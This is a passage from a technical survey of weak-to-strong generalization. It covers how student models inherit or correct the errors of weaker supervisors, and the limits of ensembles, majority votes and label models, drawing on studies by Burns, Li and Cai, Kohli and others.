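A student of one supervisor can sometimes filter out the same errors that averaging would remove. In the example by Xue and colleagues in which an error of 0.4 became 0.16, the supervisor's feature contained noise that the student did not carry over to new inputs. Averaging ten such supervisors with independent feature noise would reduce the error of the labels from 0.40 to 0.16 + 0.24/10, or 0.184. The student's error would still be 0.16, because a student of one supervisor already gives the answer that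 infinitely many of these supervisors would give on average.

Xu and colleagues base their version of the misfit theorem, which does not require convexity, on this idea. They treat the supervisor as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different one. Given the student that training produced, some supervisors are more likely than others to have been its source. Let ḡ be the average of these possible supervisors, weighted by how likely each one is. For squared loss,

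student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2√(student error × E[(s − ḡ)²])

where every quantity is also averaged over the randomness of training. If the student matches ḡ exactly, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The reason is the usual split of squared error into bias and variance: a randomly chosen supervisor's error is the error of the average plus the supervisors' variation around it, and the student has only the error of the average.

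Xu and colleagues prove that a large student approaches this average in one ridge-regression model. The supervisor's weights vary randomly with variance B, and the ratio of pseudolabels to those weights is γ, which is below 1. As the student becomes much wider than the supervisor, the misfit approaches B(1 − γ) and the last term vanishes, so the student removes a fraction 1 − γ of the supervisor's random variation.

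The model is favourable, however, because its assumptions make the part of the outputs that all supervisors share negligible as the number of dimensions grows. The part that the student fails to learn from too few pseudolabels is therefore almost entirely noise. If the supervisors agreed on something true, the student could fail to learn part of that too.

In an experiment on product reviews, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of a small model on separate parts of the data and combined their predicted probabilities. GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen-1.8B supervised two larger Qwen models. Students trained on the combined predictions consistently had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor, mainly because their predictions varied less between training runs. The advantage shrank as the student grew, which fits the idea that larger students already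 do some of the averaging.

Most of the loss came from bias, though, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. Copies of one pretrained model probably share much of their bias, so combining them would not remove most of it. Together, the supervisors were also trained on more true labels than any single one, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra data.

### Majority votes

With classification, the equivalent of averaging is usually a majority vote. If three supervisors each mislabel 20% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong when at least two of them are:

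3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

So the vote's error is 10.4%. Other patterns of overlap give very different results:

| Where the three supervisors make mistakes | Vote's error |
|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0% |
| Independently | 10.4% |
| All on the same inputs | 20% |
| Always exactly two at a time | 30% |

The last row shows that a vote can be wrong more often than any of its members. In that case, each pair of supervisors is wrong together on 10% of inputs. If instead all three were wrong together on 10% of inputs and each was wrong alone on another 10%, the pairs would overlap just as much, but the vote's error would be 10%. Pairwise correlations therefore don't determine the error of a vote, although they do determine the error of an average.

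A more accurate vote can also leave mistakes that are harder for the student to correct. Voting removes the mistakes that only one supervisor makes, but those that remain may lie close together, with few correctly labelled neighbours. This can happen even with independent supervisors, because independence limits how often their mistakes coincide but doesn't keep the shared mistakes apart from each other.

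Lang and colleagues' theorem on pseudolabel correction illustrates this. A perfect student is always right and gives similar inputs the same answer. It disagrees with the labels exactly where they are wrong, so the theorem's upper bound on its error is α(2 − 1.5c), where α is the labels' error and c is the expansion from correctly to wrongly labelled examples.

Suppose a single supervisor has an error of 0.2 and an expansion of 0.8. The bound multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the expansion. Here that factor is also 0.8, so the bound is 0.16. If the vote reduces the error to 0.104 but the expansion falls to 0.2, the factor rises to 1.7 and the bound to about 0.177. The error in the labels has nearly halved, but the bound is looser and no longer guarantees that the strong model improves on its labels. With the vote's error at 0.104, the bound is looser than the single supervisor's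 whenever the expansion is below about 0.31.

The expansion values here are invented. The student makes no mistakes in either case, so the looser bound does not mean a worse student.

More elaborate ways of voting may not improve the trained student much. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that, when labels come from simple rules, most methods of combining them do not produce a significantly better final classifier than a majority vote does.

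### How independent language models are

Calculations that assume independent mistakes are far too optimistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

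On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes,

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. This is one divided by the averaging factor r + (1 − r)/m, with k in place of m and φ in place of r. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of models with that correlation could be worth more than about 2.6. The first five provide 90% of what all nine do.

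The vote was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had made their mistakes independently, with the same error patterns on items of the same difficulty, it would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8% on these items and clearly outperformed the vote on three other datasets:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, the main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
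| SNLI, a similar task | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench, choosing the better reply | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Finding the best model requires true labels, so a developer without them might still prefer the vote. Kohli also tried weighting models by their measured accuracy and, separately, estimating each model's reliability from the pattern of answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the vote and what independent models would have achieved. Weights based on the correlations closed about 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

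Choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same developer to 0.39 for two from different ones. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these disagreements with the human majority may not be errors, since Kohli deliberately included ambiguous items. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli trained no students, and the correlation is between the models' whole errors, including any parts a student would not inherit. The inherited parts could be more or less correlated than the whole errors, as they were in the two pairs at the start of this section.

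### Students trained on several supervisors

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a student on combined labels from five supervisors, each with about a billion parameters and from a different model family. The task was to judge whether an answer to a science question is correct. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%, and the student, Qwen-7B, reached 89.8% when trained on true labels.

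The simplest method averaged the student's loss over all the supervisors' labels, which for cross-entropy is the same as training on the average label. In the Bayesian method, the student predicts a whole distribution of possible opinions and treats the supervisors' labels as draws from it. Cui and colleagues trained students with and without the confidence term of Burns and colleagues:

| Student's supervisors | Accuracy without confidence term | Accuracy with confidence term |
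|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor of the five | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Three, averaged | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| Five, averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Without the confidence term, the student did no better with five supervisors than with the best one alone. With the term, averaging three supervisors did worse than using the best of the three, whose student scored 84.1%, but five supervisors did better than any single one. Each figure is the mean of three runs, which typically varied by about half a point to a point.

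The supervisors agreed with one another on about 75% of answers, while two independent supervisors with these accuracies would agree on only about 59%. Cui and colleagues interpret the 75% as low agreement that lets the supervisors complement each other, but it implies an error correlation of about 0.39, almost the same as Kohli found. By the averaging formula, combining five supervisors with that correlation would leave about half of a typical supervisor's squared error.

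These experiments also support Li and Cai's point that a more accurate supervisor is not necessarily more useful. In a second task, extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken requests, the least accurate supervisor produced the second-best student. The second most accurate supervisor produced a student that scored lower than the supervisor did. The results varied considerably between runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

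Another approach is to train supervisors to complement each other. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained up to five copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in sequence on the same true labels, giving more weight each time to the tokens that earlier copies got wrong. The combined copies then labelled new questions for a 7-billion-parameter student. The table compares a single supervisor with the combined ones. In the "hard" rows, the supervisors trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones.

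| Task | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC science questions | 54.0% → 57.0% | 56.7% → 58.7% | 2.7 → 1.7 |
| Quartz reasoning questions | 81.3% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 88.1% | 3.7 → 2.9 |
| Mathematics | 61.7% → 64.0% | 62.9% → 65.0% | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| ARC, hard | 43.0% → 45.8% | 45.4% → 46.7% | 2.4 → 0.9 |
| Quartz, hard | 81.0% → 82.0% | 83.3% → 85.7% | 2.3 → 3.7 |
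| Mathematics, hard | 33.0% → 37.0% | 55.9% → 59.7% | 22.9 → 22.7 |

The student improved on every task, but its gain over its own supervision usually shrank. This would be expected under Li and Cai's theory, in which averaging supervisors can cancel errors the student would have filtered out as well as errors it would have inherited. They prove that, with non-negative weights, some single supervisor always achieves the largest possible gain. A smaller gain therefore doesn't show that combining supervisors has failed.

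These students also trained on the supervisors' true labels, so the results mix two kinds of supervision. On mathematics, the student scored 62.9% with true labels alone. Adding one supervisor's pseudolabels left the score unchanged, while adding the combined supervisors' pseudolabels raised it to 65.0%. Agrawal and colleagues also tested Pythia students of many sizes without the true labels and found consistent improvements, except when the models were too small to learn the task.

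Combining copies of one model has sometimes improved the labels without improving the student. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 on random resamples of the same science questions. Combining them raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. Among the students, GPT-2 Medium improved by 1.9 points and GPT-2 Large by 1.2, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 68.2%, below the accuracy of its new labels.

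Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between the models had become too wide for better supervision to help. The result would be the same if the student already filtered out the mistakes that averaging removes, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

They also compared two ways of combining GPT-2 Medium supervisors. Seven copies trained on resampled data reached 71.4% accuracy together, and classifiers reading 13 different layers of the network reached 71.9%. The resampled copies were less accurate but produced better students, with 72.7% against 72.1% for GPT-2 Large and 73.8% against 73.1% for GPT-2 XL. This would be expected if classifiers built on one network share more inherited error. But the test set had only 2,000 examples, so each figure has a standard error of about one point, and the differences between students could easily be due to chance.

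Training supervisors in sequence worked less well here than for Agrawal and colleagues. One method raised the labels' accuracy by 0.1 points and the other by 1.0, but the student, GPT-2 XL, did slightly worse with both. The later supervisors in each sequence were much weaker, and some were close to guessing.

A developer can pick one supervisor for each input instead of combining every supervisor's answer. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024), the supervisors form a hierarchy, from generalists to specialists in increasingly narrow parts of the task. Training alternates between assigning each example to a supervisor and updating the student on the assigned labels. This could avoid diluting a specialist's correct answer with other supervisors' mistakes. But true labels are unavailable, so the method chooses supervisors using the latest student's output in place of those labels.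 A supervisor that makes the same mistake as the student will therefore look like the right choice.

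## Errors that supervisor labels cannot reveal

If a theorem's upper bound on the student's error is no lower than the supervisor's error, as Lang and colleagues found for positive film reviews, the student may still improve on the supervisor, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Showing that the student cannot correct the supervisor's errors requires a separate proof that covers every method using only the supervisor's labels.

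### Two targets that fit the same labels

Suppose a supervisor's labels equal f + h. The target may be f, in which case the supervisor errs by h. It may also be f + h, in which case the supervisor makes no mistakes. No learner can be right in both cases if three premises hold:

1. The learner has only the inputs, the supervisor's labels and what it can compute from them.
2. Nothing the learner already knows rules out f or f + h as the target.
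3. The supervisor would give the same labels in both cases.

The learner then receives identical data in both cases, so it produces the same student s. (If it makes random choices, it produces each possible student with the same probability.) The student's two possible errors satisfy

E[(s − f)²] + E[(s − f − h)²] ≥ E[h²]/2

so at least one of them is E[h²]/4 or more. The student f + h/2 achieves this minimum. If h has a squared size of 4, that student has an error of 1 in both cases. A student that removes h completely has an error of 0 if the target is f, but 4 if the target is f + h.

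Li and Cai prove that the same ambiguity exists with any number of supervisors, because adding h to the target and subtracting it from every supervisor's mistake leaves all the labels unchanged. Unlimited unlabelled inputs don't resolve it, and neither does training many students and comparing them. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee that a student will learn the target. A student that happens to remove h is still right whenever the target is f, but its developer cannot tell from the labels that the target is f.

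### Why agreement does not expose a shared error

If two supervisors share an error h and have individual errors a and b, their labels differ by a − b, which does not reveal h. Li and Cai prove that disagreements among supervisors determine how each supervisor's error differs from the group's average error, but not the average itself. The best weights for the supervisors also depend on the average error, because a supervisor whose deviation offsets it should get more weight.

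The errors that language models share are common enough to matter. Kohli found that nine models judging how pairs of sentences relate were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their mistakes were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. About half of the wrong answers on those 51 pairs were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. Hossain and colleagues calculate that a unanimous verdict from ten open-weight models provides only as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

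### Two worlds with opposite answers

A developer with several supervisors has to decide whether to train a student on their labels and how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds that have identical labels but different correct answers to both questions.

Let u, z and v be independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisors' labels are:

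- supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The target is ½u + v in the first world and −½u − v in the second. In both worlds, a least-squares student learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from supervisor 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Gain from supervisor 2 | 3 | −1 |
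| Student's error with true labels | 1 | 1 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |

In the first world, supervisor 1 differs from the target by 1.5u + z, so its squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student leaves out v, which was correct, and so adds 1 to the error. In the second world, the target contains −v, so leaving out v reduces that part of the error from 4 to 1.

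With a weight of 5/8 on supervisor 1, the student outputs ½u + z, and its error is 2 in the first world and 3 in the second. With equal weights it outputs z, and its error is 2.25 in both. Regret is the excess over the best achievable error, so equal weights have a regret of 0.25. Li and Cai prove that no method without true labels can guarantee a lower expected regret in both worlds. No such method can predict whether supervisor 1's gain is positive with more than 50% reliability in both worlds, either.

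The student does not cause this ambiguity, since it would outperform both supervisors in either world if trained on true labels. The ambiguity remains even if we remove v, which the student cannot represent, from both targets. With the targets ½u and −½u, the misfit theorem correctly gives a gain of 1 for each supervisor in both worlds, but the best weights are still 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Earlier, we could choose between supervisors A and B by misfit alone only because we knew that their errors were equal.

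### From no guarantee to impossibility

A supervisor's mistake that lies inside the student's class leaves no misfit, so a least-squares student gains nothing, as with supervisor D, which erred by 1.5u. If u distinguishes long essays from short ones, a developer who knows that length should not affect the grade could still remove the mistake by removing u from the student's features. But if we know only that the target is in the student's linear class, the two-target argument applies to every method, because that class contains both f and f + 1.5u. Burns and colleagues created errors of this kind by giving the supervisor a subset of the student's features, because they expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors.

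A supervisor's mistakes can also form a cluster with no neighbours outside it. The expansion c is then 0, so Lang and colleagues' bound does not guarantee any gain. But if the cluster consists of sarcastic reviews, a student that learned about sarcasm in pretraining may still label them all correctly.

If we know only that the target gives neighbours the same label, we cannot guarantee that the student will correct the supervisor's errors in a cluster the supervisor mislabels entirely. With two classes, reversing the true labels throughout the cluster gives another possible target, under which the supervisor's labels there are all correct. Each of the student's predictions in the cluster is right under one target and wrong under the other. If the cluster contains 10% of all inputs, no method can therefore guarantee an error below 5%.

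Lang and colleagues also assume that the supervisor mislabels less than half of the covered examples in each class. If it mislabels 60% of a class whose examples are all similar, their theorems do not apply, and training can raise the error on that class to 100%. This happens because a student that gives all these examples the same answer fits the labels best by getting every one wrong.

Some methods may succeed even when the supervisor mislabels most examples of a class. Suppose a supervisor makes random errors, labeling 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews as positive. A learner given these rates can group many similar reviews and classify the group as positive if more than 25% of its labels are positive. With enough labels, it will be right almost every time, although the supervisor mislabels most positive reviews. Without the rates, the learner has no basis for choosing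 25% as the threshold.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove an impossibility result for inputs whose most likely noisy label differs from their most likely true label. Suppose that up to a share ε of inputs may be like this and there are K classes. For every learner that uses only the noisy labels, there is then some task on which its expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

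(1 − 1/K)ε

plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. With two classes and ε = 10%, the excess is at least 5 points. The reason is again that different targets fit the same labels, each assigning a different class to the affected inputs. The limit holds even for a learner that knows which inputs may be affected. By guessing at random on those inputs, such a learner can bring its excess error down to the limit, apart from a term that shrinks with more data.

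For a supervisor that always gives the same label to the same input, ε is its error rate. With two classes, therefore, no method can guarantee to remove more than half of the supervisor's error without an assumption about the target or the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if the model class contains the best predictor of the noisy labels, training on those labels as if they were all correct has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data. So in the worst case, a more elaborate method can reduce the excess by at most half with two classes, and by less with more classes. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly find that the worst-case error is at least proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without strong assumptions about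 the data.

Mistakes caused by missing features can be undetectable in the same way. If a supervisor has access only to grammar, and grammar is uncorrelated with argument, its labels are the same whether a good argument raises the grade or lowers it. By contrast, the limit on early stopping applies to one family of students, not to every method. Under that limit, the student's error is at best about the square of the supervisor's.

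### Knowledge that rules out a target

Experiments find gains because real tasks are not worst cases and real students start with some prior knowledge. Pretraining can provide that knowledge by ruling out one of the two targets. In Lang and colleagues' review example, the labels fit both the reviewer's opinion and the presence of "incredible" or "horrible". A student that counts words learns the trigger-word rule. The student built on SentenceBERT's pretrained features could not fit the labels exactly and learned something closer to the reviewer's opinion.

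This kind of knowledge comes from outside the supervisor's labels, and it may be wrong. Features that exclude the supervisor's rule could also exclude the truth. A preference for simple functions favours f over f + h if h is complicated, as it was for the narrow random-feature supervisors. But "contains the word incredible" is a much simpler rule than "expresses a favourable opinion", so the same preference can favour mistakes tied to a misleading cue.

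Partial knowledge of the target is sometimes enough to guarantee a gain. In the two-world example, the gain from supervisor 1 is 1 − 2E[fv]. If the developer knows that the part of the target outside the student's class has a squared size of at most r², the gain must be between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r, and Li and Cai prove that nothing else in the labels can narrow this range. A gain is therefore certain if r is below ½, which agrees with the earlier rule that the misfit, here 1, must exceed four times the squared size of what the student cannot represent. With r = 1, the range runs from −1 to 3, and the gains in the two worlds are its endpoints.

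The third premise can fail when we know how the supervisors were trained, because a supervisor trained on a different target would usually have given different labels. If each supervisor is the exact least-squares fit to the target on known features, its labels reveal the part of the target that those features can express, and only the part that no supervisor's features can express remains unknown.

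That part can still reverse the decision. One of Li and Cai's examples translates into grading essays. Grammar, argument and style are independent, and the grade is

grammar + argument ± 2 × style

so good style raises the grade in one world and lowers it in the other. Supervisor 1 sees only grammar, and supervisor 2 sees only argument. The student has a single feature, grammar − argument + 2 × style. Both supervisors are trained perfectly on unlimited true labels, and each has an error of 5 in both worlds.

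A student of supervisor 1 has an error of 4.83 if good style raises the grade and 7.5 if it lowers it. For a student of supervisor 2, these numbers are swapped. If the developer has no true labels and cannot use negative weights, the best strategy is to weight the supervisors equally. The student then always outputs 0, for an error of 6 in both cases and a regret of about 1.17. Knowing each supervisor's error would not help the developer, because those errors are the same in both cases.

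This problem arises because the student's only feature contains style, which neither supervisor sees. Li and Cai prove that for least-squares supervisors, the labels and training rules determine the best weights if and only if the students trained by each supervisor all have the same component in the directions that no supervisor sees. The labels and rules determine all the gains only if that component is zero for every student. In the essay example, a third supervisor that saw style would solve the problem. Developers have no training equations of this kind for language-model supervisors.

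### Label models and independence

Label models use how often supervisors agree with each other to estimate how accurate they are. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known one in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The model's key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that the annotators' answers are independent given the true label.

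The calculation is short if there are two equally common classes and each supervisor is equally accurate on both. Code the labels as +1 and −1, and let aⱼ be twice supervisor j's accuracy minus 1. Under independence, the average product of the labels from supervisors 1 and 2 is a₁a₂, and likewise for the other pairs. With three supervisors,

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃)

Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² = 0.64 and a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 70% or 10%, 20% and 30%. Both sets fit the labels equally well, because reversing every true label leaves the agreement unchanged. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) rules out the second set by assuming that the average supervisor is better than chance. According to *Learning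 From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), three annotators are also enough in the general Dawid–Skene model if they label enough of the same data and their confusion matrices, which give the probability of each answer for each true class, are invertible.

The calculation fails when the supervisors share an error. Suppose the three supervisors are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate on some other labelling, which differs from the true one on 20% of inputs, and their remaining mistakes are independent. They agree exactly as often as before, so the label model again estimates accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The true accuracy of the first supervisor is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the others' are 68% and 62%. Agreement rates cannot rule out such a shared error, so the calculation relies on the independence assumption to exclude it. *Integrated Weak Learning* (2022) makes the general point that weak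 labels, however many sources they come from, cannot guarantee recovery of the true model when their relationship to the true labels is unknown.

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, apply a label model to short programs that each label part of the data, such as the trigger-word rule for reviews. The method estimates each program's accuracy and coverage, uses these estimates to calculate class probabilities for every example, and trains a student on those probabilities. For programs with accuracies between 80% and 90%, they prove that the student's excess error falls with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as is usual with true labels. The model can also use the information that two programs are similar, or that one corrects the other, but users must supply it because it does not come from the labels.

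The proof also assumes that an example's features contain no information about its class beyond what the programs' labels provide. Lang and colleagues object that training a student would then be pointless, because the combined labels would already contain everything the student could use. So the theorem accounts for the error from estimating the programs' accuracies, but it excludes the gains that weak-to-strong theory is meant to explain.

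Li and Cai identify the independence condition that would help in choosing weights. Each supervisor's labels must equal a multiple of the target plus an error, and that error must be uncorrelated with the outputs of students trained on the other supervisors. The usual condition, that the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the target, does not guarantee this, because training can introduce a correlation. With at least three supervisors, their condition normally leaves only the overall scale of the target unknown, but the gains remain undetermined.

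### What true labels add

True labels remove the first premise, since the learner no longer depends on supervisors alone. To choose weights for m supervisors, a developer needs to know the target only in the directions in which their students differ, and there are at most m − 1 of these. Known training rules may settle some of them. Li and Cai measure what remains by an effective number of dimensions, d, which need not be a whole number. With n true labels and label noise of variance σ², the smallest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

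σ²d/n

as long as the part of the target that the developer's prior estimate misses is not large compared with the noise. The number of features the student has does not matter.

In the two-world example, the students differ only along u, so d is 1. The developer can multiply each true label by u and average the results to estimate a value that is either ½ or −½. With n true labels and a noise variance of 1, the expected regret is 2/n. Eight true labels therefore give an expected regret of 0.25, the same as equal weights, and 100 reduce it to 0.02.

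A developer could instead train the student on the true labels alone. Li and Cai compare the two options in an idealized model with Gaussian features. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the target has about 100 effective dimensions in the student's features, d is 4, and the best mixture of students has an error of 0.1. Using the true labels only to choose the mixture's weights is then better when there are fewer than about (100 − 4)/0.1 = 960 labels. With more labels, training on them alone is better because of the mixture's own error.

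The number of labels needed to determine whether a gain is positive is of order σ²/γ² for a gain or loss of size γ, so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. In simulations, Li and Cai increased the number of supervisors from 2 to 256. When every gain depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to get all the signs right 90% of the time, regardless of the number of supervisors. When the gains depended on independent quantities, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

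Averages like these can hide rare regions. If the developer draws inputs at random for true labelling, a region that contains a share p of all inputs receives none of the n labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a region with one input in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 labels will miss it. In a simple model with noiseless labels, where each region has its own unknown target value of size at most B, Li and Cai prove that the best guaranteed regret is exactly the sum over regions of

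pB²(1 − p)ⁿ

A rare region therefore matters to the average error only if mistakes there are very large. Take ten regions, each with pB² = 1. With 100 true labels, the regret falls from 10 to about 0.0003 if each region contains a tenth of the inputs, but only to about 9 if each contains one input in 1,000. The average products of the supervisors' and students' outputs are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which case applies. More unlabelled inputs cannot replace the missing true labels, but a developer who suspects a particular region can deliberately label examples from it.

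All of this requires the true labels to be right on average. Li and Cai show that if these labels have an unknown bias b that depends on the input, even an unlimited number of them reveals only f + b. If the people who check a model's work share its supervisor's misconception, their labels cannot rule out either of the two targets that the supervisor's labels left possible.

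## Systematic errors that students learn in experiments

In theory, a student tends to copy errors that it can represent, that have few correctly labelled neighbours or that it learns quickly. Experimenters can test these predictions by planting known errors in the labels or by checking which of a supervisor's real mistakes reappear in its student.

### Planted errors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared errors that a student could easily imitate with errors that it could not. They froze a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and trained linear classifiers on its features to judge answers to science questions. The student used all the features and each supervisor used only some, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 true labels and labelled another 13,000 questions. The team also made two other sets of labels. They made one by flipping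 true labels at random until their accuracy matched a supervisor's, and the other by adding random flips to a supervisor's labels.

| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor's, based on some of the student's features | No substantial gain; it copied many of the errors |
| Random flips | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A supervisor's plus random flips | About as accurate as the supervisor without the flips |

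The linear theories predict all three results. With the mixed labels, the student filtered out the random errors and learned the systematic ones. The classifiers were logistic, so the pattern holds for at least one loss other than the squared loss used in most of the proofs.

The next test used ordinary fine-tuning on the language tasks. The team started from true labels and flipped as many as the real supervisor had got wrong, choosing which to flip in one of five ways:

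- at random
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently right

The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely, although every set of labels had the same accuracy. Students trained on the real supervisor's labels often improved at first and then began to copy its errors. Students began copying much sooner when the errors were in the longest examples, and they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

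A student learns a rule about length early because the rule is simple, so early stopping does not filter it out. Paraphrases of a long text are usually long too, so the neighbours of a mislabelled long text tend to be mislabelled as well, and expansion is low. Both theories are therefore consistent with the difference between length errors and random errors, but neither predicts its size.

In the most direct test, Burns and colleagues kept the pseudolabels unchanged but made them easier to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that said whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student still had its pretrained knowledge of the task, but it could now match every label by copying the supervisor's stated judgment. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The misfit theorem gives the same result for a linear student, because a feature that contains the supervisor's label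 lets the student represent all of the supervisor's errors.

### What the confidence term changes

The confidence term of Burns and colleagues replaces part of each pseudolabel with the student's own current answer. For a yes-or-no task, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no")

The weight α rises over the first fifth of training from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. The cutoff between "yes" and "no" moves so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which assumes that the classes are balanced.

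Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and a large student answers "no". The student then trains towards a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for "yes", so it keeps its answer. If the student has already learned the supervisor's error and answers "yes", it trains towards 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95, and the term reinforces the error. The term therefore protects a correct answer only if the student gives that answer before it learns the error.

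On the language tasks, the term reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. It also made the choice of when to stop training less important. When the gap between the models was large, using the true labels to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by about 5 points with the term and 15 without it. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, average PGR with the term was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Some tasks still showed a clear gain, but the average was indistinguishable from zero.

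The benefit of the confidence term also depends on model size, and the term made small students slightly worse. The open-source research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Llama 3 8B as the student and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. Students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is compatible with the 2023 results, where the term also had little effect on models of roughly this size.

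### Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes as students grow

Students copy many errors even when nobody has tampered with the labels. Burns and colleagues found that students trained without the confidence term often agreed with their supervisors at a rate higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor labels 70 of 100 examples correctly and its student agrees with it on 85, the student must have copied at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

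The team found in 2023 that larger students copy fewer of these errors, and suggests this is because pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

Later evidence on this trend is thin. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that larger students agree less with their supervisor, but under ordinary training agreement fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Those figures include examples that the supervisor labelled correctly, so the extra disagreement could be corrections, new mistakes or both. EleutherAI's experiment used only one pair of models, so it does not test the trend.

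Lower agreement does not always mean a better student. On chess puzzles, agreement also fell as students got larger, but larger students recovered less of the performance gap. Some students of very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

If large students already imitate badly, making imitation harder may add little. Burns and colleagues tried several methods that the theories would suggest, without tuning them thoroughly:

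| Method | Related theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight penalties, or low-rank updates to the weights | Limited training | No significant improvement |
| Penalizing different answers to rephrased inputs | Similar examples | No improvement on the datasets tested |
| Adding random errors to the pseudolabels | Filtering of noise | Less imitation, but no better final accuracy |

A student's outputs can also copy its supervisor's errors even when its internal features would allow correct answers. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's features and 78% using its features after fine-tuning on pseudolabels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's features, although a developer still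 needs true labels to extract them.

### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation links a cue to the label in most of the data but not in a minority group. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the cue is the background, and a classifier that relies on it can misclassify a cow in the desert. Liu and colleagues study how this failure passes from supervisor to student.

As before, ℓ and u are the shares of unusual backgrounds in the supervisor's labelled data and in the pseudolabelled data. Let t be their share in the test data. The vector a describes how far the supervisor's background features shift between typical and unusual photographs, relative to their spread. The vector b is the part of the corresponding shift in the student's features that lies in directions the two models share. With enough pseudolabels, the errors that come from the background are proportional to

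supervisor: |(t − ℓ)a|²

student: |(u − ℓ)a + (t − u)b|²

If the two datasets have the same mix (u = ℓ) and there are enough pseudolabels, the student's error is |(t − ℓ)b|², which is no larger than the supervisor's. If the models' background features are identical, b equals a and the student inherits the whole background error, whatever u is.

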